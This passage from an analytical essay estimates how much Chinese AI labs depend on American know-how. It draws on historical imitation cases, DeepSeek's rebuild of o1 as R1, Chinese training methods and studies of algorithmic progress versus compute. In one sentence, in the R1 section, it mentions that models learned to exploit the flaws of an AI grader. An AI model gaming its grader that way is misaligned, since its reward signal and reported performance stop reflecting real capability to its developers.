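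Comparing China with the original developer causes the same problem here as in Mansfield's study. If China needs as long to build a stealth fighter as the United States did, imitation has saved no time relative to the American programme, and the slowdown factor appears to be 1. But China began with a weaker aircraft industry and might have needed much longer without any American designs or aircraft to study. The Gillis show that theft doesn't make a follower equal to the leader, but their cases don't yield a slowdown factor because they don't show how fast the follower would have been without it.

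### What carries over to language models

The cases differ in what the follower would have lost, and most of them cover only part of Campos's question.

| Case | Rough slowdown factor | What the follower would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| 48 manufactured products (Mansfield) | 1.4 on average; between 1 and 2.5 for about half | The finished product as a model to copy |
| East German industry (Glitz and Meyersson) | 1.7 to 3 | Stolen information only |
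| East German electronics (Glitz and Meyersson, ITIF) | None; growth might have stopped | Stolen information only |
| Soviet atomic bomb (Holloway, MiGFlug) | About 1.2 to 1.5 | Stolen information only |
| Chinese stealth fighters (Gilli and Gilli) | Unknown | American designs and aircraft to study |
| Espionage against American firms (Kao and Tadepalli) | Unknown | Stolen information only |

Language models differ most from fighter jets in how easy they are to copy. A copy of a model's weights performs exactly as well as the original if its new owner has the chips to run it, whereas someone copying a fighter has to work out again how to cast the turbine blades. Training code can also be copied exactly, although code written for one company's computers may need a lot of adaptation to run on another's. The Gillis' argument therefore applies much better to the manufacture of advanced chips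 than to the models that run on them.

A language model also doesn't need to be as reliable as a jet engine. Developers can sell one that gets some answers wrong and improve it after release. They can test a copied method on a small model in days, so they soon find out whether they have understood it. All this makes copying more profitable than it is for the weapons the Gillis studied, and language models may be closer to Farley's easier technologies.

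But a follower that knows the result of an experiment on a large model still has to carry out its own training run, and it may also have to repeat some of the tests if its data or hardware differ from the leader's. Like the reactors that the Soviet Union had to build for itself, these training runs limit how much time a follower can save, however much it knows.

Mansfield's average probably understates the role of search in AI. His costs included factories and marketing, which a copier also has to pay for. In AI, experiments take most of the compute, so search is probably a larger share of the work and copying should save more. So for an equally able follower with no leader to copy, a factor somewhat above 1.4 seems more likely than one below it. Factors of five or more can occur, as in the East German electronics industry, but that industry was a much weaker follower than China's AI labs,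 which already train models close to the American level.

Tacit knowledge makes some of the leader's advantage hard to copy. Researchers who have trained many large models learn to judge which results from small models will hold up in big ones, and how to rescue a training run that is going wrong. A paper or a stolen file may not contain any of this. Chinese labs can acquire it by hiring people who have it or by training large models themselves. The more of it they already have, the less they would lose if American know-how were no longer available.

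The cases also differ in how long the follower keeps copying. The Soviet project needed one working design, and each of Mansfield's firms copied one product. In AI the target changes every few months, so a follower needs a steady supply of new information, as the East German industries did. If each new generation of models took Chinese labs 1.4 times as long without American know-how, the slowdown factor would stay at 1.4, but the delay would keep growing. Work that now takes them five years would take seven, so they would finish it two years late.

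## What Chinese labs rebuilt and what they invented

The better Chinese developers are at their own research, the less they would lose without American know-how. Most Chinese labs publish papers on how they built their models, and these give some evidence of their research ability. Since 2023 the labs have rebuilt several American advances, some within months. They have also invented methods that developers elsewhere now use, most of which make models cheaper to train or run.

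### How long the rebuilding took

The table shows how long Chinese labs took to match some important American models. The GPT-4 dates come from Epoch AI's record of the gap. The GPT-4o row follows SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates*, which grants that DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4o but notes that GPT-4o was already old by then. The last row concerns agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

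| Advance | American model | What outsiders knew | Chinese match | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-level chatbot | GPT-4, March 2023 | Test scores and the product's behaviour, but not its design | First model to overtake GPT-4, May 2024 | 14 |
| GPT-4o-level chatbot | GPT-4o, May 2024 | The same | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 7 |
| Reasoning, mathematics only | o1-preview, September 2024 | The general method and a few samples of its reasoning | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, late 2024 | under 4 |
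| Reasoning, most subjects | o1, announced September 2024 | The same | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 |
| Long-running agents | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Test scores and the product's behaviour | GLM-5.2, June 2026, on one simulated network attack | just under 7 |

Chinese labs took the least time to reproduce reasoning, probably because a lab can add it to a model it has already pre-trained. To match GPT-4, they had to pre-train a much better model.

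The agent row is the weakest. It rests on a single simulation, and the best American models have since got much further in it than even Kimi K3. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution who testified to a US House committee in April, also saw a clear American lead on long tasks.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* on 12 September 2024. The company disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to improve its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning and more time spent on each problem. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4o.

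The announcement didn't describe the learning algorithm, the practice problems or the amount of compute. OpenAI published a few complete chains of thought but showed users only summaries, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

Outsiders tried to work out the rest. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* went through the announcement almost phrase by phrase, and *o1 a technical primer* cites the researcher Sasha Rush's view that quite a lot could be reconstructed from it. Some of the guesses were misleading, at least for anyone who wanted the simplest method that works. For example, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought OpenAI had trained o1 on examples of step-by-step reasoning written by people.

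DeepSeek found it could do without such examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company started from V3-Base, the pre-trained version of its V3 model, and gave it problems with checkable answers. In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems. A program rewarded answers that were correct and properly laid out, whatever the reasoning behind them. DeepSeek did not use a second AI model to grade the reasoning, because it had seen models learn to exploit a grader's flaws.

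After 10,400 steps, accuracy on the AIME had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The answers had also grown much longer, and the model had begun to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how. DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero. It reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed Chinese and English. To make the final R1, DeepSeek trained V3-Base on a few thousand cleaned-up examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned on about 800,000 further examples and applied reinforcement learning again.

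R1 came out on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement. It scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, against 79.2 for the December version of o1. It scored 71.5 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, against o1's 75.7, and 53.3 percent on the Aider programming test, against 61.7. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* lists 11 tests for which DeepSeek gave both models' scores, and o1 scored higher on six. R1 hadn't simply memorised old exams, since it solved 75 percent of the 2025 AIME, which took place after its release, against o1's 80.

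Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform) and that training o1 took ten times as much. It calls the o1 figure speculative because the estimate relies on two assumptions, that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that it used comparatively little compute for reinforcement learning. If those assumptions hold, almost all of the difference comes from the models that the two companies started with. The difference doesn't show what either company spent on working out how to train a reasoning model.

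The reinforcement learning was cheap. Guo and colleagues report that all the training that turned V3-Base into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, which would cost $294,000 at $2 an hour. Before DeepSeek published its figure, Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million. Epoch's estimate was higher because it assumed that the model generated far more answers in each step. Pre-training V3 took about 2.7 million chip-hours, so the later stages added only 5 or 6 percent to that. None of these figures includes failed experiments or salaries.

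The final runs were also short. R1-Zero took 198 hours and R1 about 80, together less than 12 of the 130 days. A follower that already has a strong base model can therefore reproduce an advance in post-training without the three-month training run that Epoch AI assumes. Because there is so little building to repeat, the slowdown factor for advances like this one could be well above the 1.4 suggested by Mansfield's study of manufacturers.

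### How independent R1 was

OpenAI's announcement of o1 didn't include a training method, so DeepSeek couldn't have taken its method from there. DeepSeek also had few of o1's chains of thought to train on, since OpenAI hid nearly all of them. Guo and colleagues say that V3-Base's knowledge cutoff was July 2024, two months before o1 came out, and that they added no AI-written text to its pre-training data. They concede that the web pages they collected included many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly.

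When *Nature* published the R1 paper, DeepSeek said that the model's success hadn't depended on training on rivals' outputs, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. American companies have since accused DeepSeek of distilling their models. Outsiders can't check DeepSeek's account because the company hasn't released its training data.

DeepSeek arrived at part of this approach on its own. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it published GRPO, the learning algorithm behind R1, in a paper on mathematical reasoning, so it was already rewarding models for correct answers to mathematics problems. From o1 it learned that models would keep improving if it did this on a much larger scale and let the answers run long. The record doesn't settle whether DeepSeek would have discovered that by itself within months or used the compute on something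 else.

DeepSeek was probably more than 130 days behind, since OpenAI must have finished o1 some time before announcing it. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic rebuilt the technique within about two weeks. If the rumour is true, a lab with more compute, and perhaps better informal information, needed much less time than DeepSeek, although a working prototype takes less work than a product ready for release.

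AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a useful comparison because the people who rebuilt it were academics who knew only the outline of its design. According to Epoch AI, they had a program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release. They published it in July 2021, on the same day as DeepMind's full paper. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with about 90 for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half as much training compute.

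A small team can evidently recover most of an advance if it has an outline and knows the idea works. Rebuilding an advance quickly is therefore poor evidence that a lab could have made it first. R1 shows that DeepSeek's engineers are very capable, but not how long they would have taken to develop such a model if no other lab had done so first.

### Methods from Chinese labs

Several Chinese inventions concern *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier text to predict the next word. For every earlier token (a word or piece of a word), the model stores two sets of numbers called keys and values. In a long conversation, these fill much of a chip's memory. Older methods save memory by sharing keys and values between parts of the mechanism, which reduces quality somewhat.

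DeepSeek's *multi-head latent attention*, from mid-2024, compresses the keys and values into a smaller set of numbers and works from those. In DeepSeek's own tests it gave better results than sharing keys and values between attention heads, though Epoch AI isn't sure how far to trust those tests. It also requires more arithmetic. In DeepSeek's V3, attention takes about as much arithmetic as the rest of the model once a text reaches 5,000 tokens, compared with around 50,000 in Meta's Llama 3 70B.

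*Sparse attention* goes further by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones. If the model picks 2,000 out of 100,000, it makes a fiftieth of the comparisons, though picking them also takes some work. The idea isn't Chinese, since OpenAI used a form of sparse attention in its early GPT models. DeepSeek developed a new version, which Chan says Z.ai has adopted. Moonshot combines ordinary attention with *linear attention*, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of a record of every token. Moonshot's design can handle texts of up to a million tokens.

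GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, saves compute in reinforcement learning. The usual algorithm, PPO, came from OpenAI in 2017. It trains a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with one another. Each answer's score, called its *advantage*, is

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

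Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, without a second model. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This is one reason the method needs a strong base model.

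In a test on mathematics problems, Guo and colleagues found that PPO with its usual settings did much worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did nearly as well. GRPO's advantage is mostly that it saves memory, compute and effort.

Moonshot's best-known work on training concerns the optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Most developers used one called AdamW. In 2024 Keller Jordan, a researcher based in the United States, and his collaborators introduced Muon, which evens out each change so that a few dominant patterns don't outweigh the rest. They had tried it on small models, and Moonshot adapted it to large ones. In 2025 Moonshot reported that Muon needed about half as much training compute as AdamW. The company then added a safeguard against sudden instability and used the modified optimizer to train its Kimi K2 model.

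Other savings come from engineering. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, which take half the space of the 16-bit numbers used for Llama 3. *DeepSeek R1*, a technical note on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, counts V3 among the first leading models trained this way. V3 also activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. This design requires chips to exchange a lot of data, and DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the standard H100 made for the Chinese market that exchanges data at less than half the speed. DeepSeek arranged the work so that most of the traffic ran over the fastest connections and overlapped with calculation.

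These savings add up. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) compares the 2.8 million chip-hours of V3's final run with the 30.8 million, on better chips, that Meta spent on its largest Llama 3.1 model. But Meta wasn't the most efficient American developer. Epoch AI guessed in early 2025 that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American labs in software efficiency, so some of DeepSeek's inventions may have repeated things those labs knew but hadn't published. Such rediscoveries count as much as new inventions in estimating how fast China would progress alone, because DeepSeek worked them out itself.

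Some American developers have adopted Chinese methods. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, and the chipmaker Nvidia have reported using GRPO or variants of it for their open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their training for outsiders to know whether they use any of these methods.

### Do Chinese labs only refine?

Many people in the field, including some in China, think that Chinese labs are good at improving known approaches but don't open new ones. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, called Chinese engineers experts at optimising within existing frameworks, but said that "what's still missing is a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm" (eWeek, *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*, 2026). He still thought the world's leading AI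 company in three to five years could be Chinese, while other speakers put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders below 20 percent.

The historical part of the claim is that American companies started the most important lines of research. Epoch AI's examples are modern language models built on the transformer (the network design that uses attention), scaling laws (formulas that predict how much a model improves with more compute and data) and reasoning models, all of which came from Google or OpenAI. That's true, but three cases are very few to judge by. Even with a one-in-four chance of being first each time, Chinese labs would have missed all three 42 percent of the time. Meta and Anthropic aren't on the list either, and nobody concludes that they are incapable of original research.

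Most Chinese inventions can also fairly be called refinements. *The DeepSeek Series*, a technical overview on Martin Fowler's software engineering site, finds that four DeepSeek papers tackle the same problem of how to build ever-larger models while limiting cost, memory use and instability. R1-Zero is a partial exception because it showed publicly that a model could learn to reason at this level without human examples, though OpenAI may already have known this.

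If Chinese labs trail because they lack boldness or talent, they would have trouble leading even with plenty of chips. A lack of talent seems the less likely explanation. Chan notes that as many as half the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese in 2022. But that figure may include people who work in America, where higher pay helps to keep them. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

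The main rival explanation is a shortage of compute. At the same conference, Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs had ten to a hundred times as much compute and could use it for next-generation research, while Chinese labs used most of theirs to serve customers. That leaves little for experiments that will probably fail. But Epoch AI suggests that a shortage can also push a lab to gamble on ideas that would save a lot of compute, while a lab with enormous training runs may stick to methods it trusts.

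Josephson and his colleagues found some evidence for the compute explanation by testing several known improvements on a small model. Together, three that work at any scale cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The transformer cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more, but only in large models. If the biggest ideas look unpromising in small experiments, labs with little compute will tend to miss them. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments. The study also left out reinforcement learning, so it doesn't cover the most important recent example.

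That example fits the compute explanation less well than it first seems to. DeepSeek used older chips and a 30-billion-parameter model for its preparatory experiments for R1, and the final reinforcement learning cost about as much as one American junior researcher. DeepSeek could have paid for such a run well before o1. But that cost covers only a successful run by a lab that already knew the approach was promising. OpenAI may have paid for many failed runs, and DeepSeek also needed V3, which took far more compute than the reinforcement learning.

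I find a third explanation at least as plausible as the other two.

A company that can watch others try new directions has little reason to fund failed attempts itself. It does better to wait, copy what works and make it cheaper. Tang Jie of Zhipu made a related point at the conference, arguing that young Chinese researchers could attempt breakthroughs if the constant pressure to deliver products eased. On this view, the record understates what Chinese labs would do with nobody to follow, much as East Germany's spying crowded out research that its own laboratories might have done.

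### How fast Chinese research would go alone

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If the cause is a habit of following, Chinese labs would change their behaviour once they had nobody to follow, though they would need time to learn to choose among untested ideas. If the cause is a shortage of compute, losing American know-how would give them more experiments to run on the same chips, so they would stay slow until the shortage ended.

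In both cases, refinement would slow less than the search for new directions. As an invented example, suppose that half of a year's progress at the present speed comes from refining known approaches and half from new directions, and that Chinese labs alone could refine as fast as they do now. If new directions took them three times as long, the same progress would take 6 + 18 = 24 months, twice as long as now. If new directions took ten times as long, it would take 6 + 60 = 66 months, or 5.5 times as long.

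The record supports the assumption about refinement fairly well. Attention methods, GRPO and the work on Muon came from several companies over about two years, and DeepSeek made its early refinements before o1 existed. The assumption is still a little generous, because Chinese refinements also build on American ones, as Muon shows. The record contains almost no evidence about new directions, because no Chinese lab has yet had to find one without an American example.

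The slowdown would also be uneven. Reasoning models still had plenty of room for improvement when DeepSeek copied the idea, so a lab cut off from American know-how at that point could have kept refining them for a long time. It would have fallen sharply behind only when American labs found another idea as important.

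## How much of AI progress depends on secret knowledge

Language models have improved because developers found better methods and used far more compute. Only the methods depend on know-how, so if most of the improvement came from compute, losing American know-how would slow China less than the overall speed of progress suggests. It also matters whether the methods were ever secret, because China could still use the published ones.

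### Cheaper copies and better models

Researchers usually measure improvements in methods by how much compute they save, which can be misleading. Suppose a model scores 60 points with 10 units of compute and 70 points with 100 units. A year later, another lab reaches 70 points with 10 units, a tenfold saving. If its method saves as much compute at every scale, a lab with 100 units can reach 80 points, which moves the frontier a long way.

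But the lab may have saved compute by training a small model on answers from last year's 70-point model. A larger model would gain little more from those answers, so 100 units might yield only 71 points. In that case, catch-up progress is fast, because the compute needed for last year's capability has fallen tenfold, but frontier progress is slow, because the best attainable capability has barely risen. Conversely, a method that helps only very large models raises the frontier without reducing the compute needed for last year's capability.

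Most published estimates come closer to measuring catch-up progress, which requires only release dates, test scores and compute figures. Measuring frontier progress would require knowing how well a lab would have done with today's compute and last year's methods, and labs have little reason to train a model that way.

### How quickly the compute requirement falls

The best-known estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Anson Ho and colleagues produced it in 2024 by fitting a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training. With updated data, Epoch AI gives a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 64 for the yearly factor. The estimate assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given time. Labs with more compute may well have better methods, and the researcher Parker Whitfill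 has argued that allowing for this could make the estimated growth rate of efficiency as much as nine times slower.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI.) For each of several score levels on the Artificial Analysis index, the paper draws a trend line through the training compute of models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and almost 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

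The lines range from a factor of two a year to a factor of 30,000, and some are based on two or three models. Epoch AI gives an example of how this method can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. The method treats this difference in efficiency between the two companies as a month of progress, which works out to a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, a year.

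Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made a related objection. He argued that MIRI's results depended on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose makers had reputedly used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Shah withdrew the claim after a rerun without them lowered the average from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16. He still thought the figures were too high, because later models are more likely to have been trained for the tests or to have seen the questions, and because reasoning models use extra compute when they answer, which training figures leave out. He also suggested distinguishing how fast others catch up with Grok or Llama from how fast they catch up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, which is the speed that matters for China.

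The two sides then made similar forecasts. DeepSeek trained its September 2025 model, V3.2-Exp, with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Shah expected some model to reach the same level a year later with about a thirteenth of that, while MIRI's analyst expected a twentieth. Both thought a factor of three was too low for catch-up progress.

Ho estimated in 2024 that AI training methods became three times as efficient each year. In an Epoch AI newsletter article, Ho now guesses that the rate is around ten times a year when post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval of two to 50. But Ho also explains why this guess looks suspicious. DeepSeek released V3 almost six years after OpenAI released GPT-2. At ten times a year, V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho suggests that much of the gain may have come from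 better training data, and that some methods may save more compute as models get larger.

### How much of the gain is data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the first explanation. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest size they tried, replacing the oldest data with the newest cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and replacing the oldest recipe with the newest cut it by a factor of 3.7. These savings overlap, so changing both cut compute by a factor of about 15 over the six years (1.57 a year), rather than the 44 that multiplying the separate savings would give.

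These were tiny models, and Patel and Han warn that careful filtering probably matters less for large ones, which have room for mediocre text as well as good text. Their experiment also couldn't capture the value of recipes that stop large training runs from failing, which is the purpose of many new ones.

A rough calculation for another small model gives a similar result. Nanochat, an open project by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 at about a six-hundredth of the original training cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of six, better data for eight, better learning algorithms for five and tuning the program to its hardware for 2.5. These factors are guesses, though they multiply to the right total.

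Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that better data accounts for most of the algorithmic progress in larger models. He notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes this mostly to training data that concentrates on the skills people test, such as mathematics and programming. American labs spend heavily on such data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenues of about $1 billion a year.

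If Millidge is right, much of what looks like secret method is actually data that a lab owns. A Chinese lab can hire mathematicians to write practice problems without knowing any American secrets, but it needs money and time, and it has to find out by experiment which problems help. Data is also easier to take from a rival than a training method is, because a lab can train on the answers that the rival's model gives to customers.

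### Methods that pay off at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) examines the second explanation. Ho's estimate of a threefold gain each year implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find out where it came from, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the best-known improvements of that period. Most of the improvements individually saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9.

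The researchers then trained models of different sizes to compare the transformer with the LSTM, the earlier standard design, which reads text one token at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with size. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023, which was less than the top models used, gives an advantage of about 350-fold.

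A second idea also mattered more for larger models. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a bigger model on less text or a smaller model on more. OpenAI's 2020 rule for this tradeoff used too little text, and DeepMind corrected it in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. The correction makes little difference for small models but gave a 3.7-fold gain at the same 2023 level of compute. All the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues counted gave only a 2.6-fold gain combined. The total gain from all the improvements is about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

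So most of the gain they could explain came from two ideas, and their inventors published both. Much of the apparent progress since then came from these ideas becoming more useful as compute grew. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* illustrates this with a hypothetical lab that adopts the transformer in 2018 and never changes its methods again. As the lab trains larger models, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM keeps growing, and the usual measures would record years of algorithmic progress even though nobody had discovered anything new.

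The exact figures are uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues trained only small models and extrapolated the trend across about five powers of ten, and an earlier version of their study gave a total of 6,930. They ran no experiments on data, and their analysis stops in 2023. A more basic limit for the question of secrets is that they could test only published improvements.

People inside the companies describe a steadier stream of discoveries. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every leading company regularly finds ways to use compute more efficiently. Most improve efficiency by a factor of about 1.2, some by a factor of two and a few by a factor of ten. He guessed that together they improve it about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* disputes this rate, which would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years. It estimates that core learning algorithms,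 apart from the transformer itself, have improved less than tenfold since 2018, and suggests that Amodei may be counting some improvements in hardware as improvements in method. But its author acknowledges having no experience training language models, and Amodei can see unpublished work that outsiders can't. The companies could be making the regular discoveries he describes, but gaining less from them than he thinks.

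Model size also affects which secrets are worth having. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small models but disappoint in large ones. A lab that can't run many full-size tests may therefore gain more from knowing which ideas the leading lab kept than from the ideas themselves.

### The "secret sauce" study

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tries to measure how much of a model's performance comes from its developer's own technology. Thompson also worked on the Gundlach study, so the two studies are not fully independent. The data cover the training compute and MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a broad multiple-choice test, and the scores are adjusted for lucky guesses.

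The study fits one equation to all the models:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Log-odds stretch a percentage scale so that gains near 0 and 100 count for more. A score of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, 73 percent has 1 and 88 percent has 2. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79, enough to raise a score from 50 to 69 percent. The period effect captures methods that spread to everyone, which the study calls shared progress. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", covers any lasting difference between companies, including data, engineering and the use of stronger models as teachers. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

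An effect of size *e* is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(*e*/0.79). The period effect for the latest models is 0.69, so shared progress over the whole period was equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.5.

Mertens and colleagues apply the equation to two pairs of models. The first pair is the best model at the start of the period, Llama 2 70B, which scored 30 percent, and the best at the end, GPT-4.5, which scored 85 percent and used about 5,000 times as much compute. The second pair is an early Google model and a later Nvidia model that scored about the same (17 and 18 percent) with a fiftieth of the compute. The table shows how much each part of the equation contributed to the change in log-odds.

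| Contribution | Best models | Small models at about the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own technology | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to compute. Among the best models, compute accounts for more than the entire improvement, and the developer's own technology adds little. Small models came to use less compute, and shared progress and developers' own technology made up for the loss in about equal parts. Know-how mainly reduced the compute needed for existing capabilities. It mattered somewhat more when the study used a mathematics test instead of MMLU-Pro.

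The differences between developers look large. Microsoft gets about 60 times as much from its compute as small developers do, OpenAI about ten times and DeepSeek 2.3 times. But the estimates for the companies that matter most are very imprecise. For OpenAI, the standard error implies a 95 percent interval from about a fifth to more than 500 times as much. The estimates for Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek are also statistically indistinguishable from those for small developers. Even within a single company, an efficient model can get 41 times as much from its compute as an inefficient one.

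DeepSeek's figure is probably also too low. The study puts the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 at 10²⁵·⁸ operations, about 16 times Epoch AI's estimate for R1, which includes V3's pre-training. The study estimates compute by multiplying a model's parameters by the amount of text it trained on. Counting all of V3's parameters, instead of the small share active for each token, would explain most of the discrepancy and make DeepSeek look far less efficient than it is. The study therefore can't show that OpenAI knows much more than DeepSeek.

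The compute figures for large closed models are outsiders' estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without these models and still found that compute was the main source of progress.

Compute's exact share is less certain. Among only the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times as much compute added 0.47 points instead of 0.79. At that rate, the increase in compute from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 explains about 1.7 of the 2.5 points, or roughly two thirds of the improvement. Shared progress among these larger models would be worth a factor of about 50 rather than 7.5. On this estimate, compute still matters most, but know-how matters much more than the headline figure suggests.

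Some know-how is also counted as compute. Engineers can train a model on tens of thousands of chips only if they can keep the chips busy and the run stable. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on the February essay, collects figures for how much of their chips' theoretical speed developers actually used. It was 30 percent on a single chip in 2019 and about 40 percent on 16,000 chips in 2024. Keeping 16,000 chips as busy as one is a considerable achievement, even if the gain looks small, but a study that counts only the operations performed records it as more compute.

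### Is scaling known methods enough?

One of the replies to Campos suggested that scale alone might get China to the frontier. The studies above make this a serious argument, because more compute reliably improves performance and the most valuable methods are public. A lab without a secret method can reach the same capability by using more compute. If the method reduces the compute needed by a factor of four, and the lab's compute grows about fourfold a year, as it has for notable models, the lab arrives a year late. On this view, secrets affect how much compute a lab needs and when it reaches the frontier, but not whether it does.

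Mertens and colleagues similarly conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without better access to compute. Epoch AI also considers compute the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and doubts that copied methods can make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. But the argument works only for a country that can obtain the extra compute. For a lab short of chips, a secret that cuts the compute needed by a factor of four may determine whether it can train the model at all. The delay also grows if the leader keeps finding new secrets.

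Whether a slower lab ever catches up also depends on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose budget grows every year with one whose budget stays the same and who gains only from better hardware and methods. On any measure with a ceiling, such as a test score out of 100, the gap between them eventually vanishes, even if the poorer developer's methods improve more slowly, as long as they keep improving. On the many measures without a ceiling, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, the gap can last or grow forever. Scaling alone may therefore be enough to reach a fixed capability, such as the level of GPT-5, but not a frontier that keeps moving.

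Reasoning models are the main evidence against the argument, since o1's large gain over GPT-4o in mathematics came from a new kind of training. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because their data didn't cover the compute these models use while answering. When they added these models, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor. Their data end in March 2025, two months after R1 came out, and Gundlach and colleagues' data end in 2023, so the evidence that compute dominates mostly predates reasoning models. Ho observed in 2026 that models had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

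A defender of the scaling argument can reply that more compute could have substituted for reasoning training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that reasoning training raised early models' scores on science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. If so, a lab could have matched those gains by scaling up pre-training, at great expense. It isn't clear that this holds for harder problems, which may require more pre-training than any lab could afford. Reasoning training also depended on earlier scaling. Ho thinks it would probably have done little for a model as weak as GPT-2, so a lab that kept scaling known methods would at least have reached the point where reasoning training could work.

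Reasoning models show that a new method can matter as much as years of extra compute, but they don't show that keeping it secret matters. DeepSeek apparently reproduced o1 without any leaks, so preventing leaks would have changed little in this case. If no American lab had been ahead, however, DeepSeek would not have learned from an announcement that the approach worked at full scale, and it could have taken much longer to build a reasoning model.

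## Training on the outputs of American models

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, lets a lab learn from a rival's model without knowing how the rival built it. American companies and officials accuse most of the leading Chinese labs of distilling American models on a very large scale. How much those labs would lose if they had to stop depends on what a model can learn from another model's answers and on what the labs could use instead.

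### Learning from answers alone

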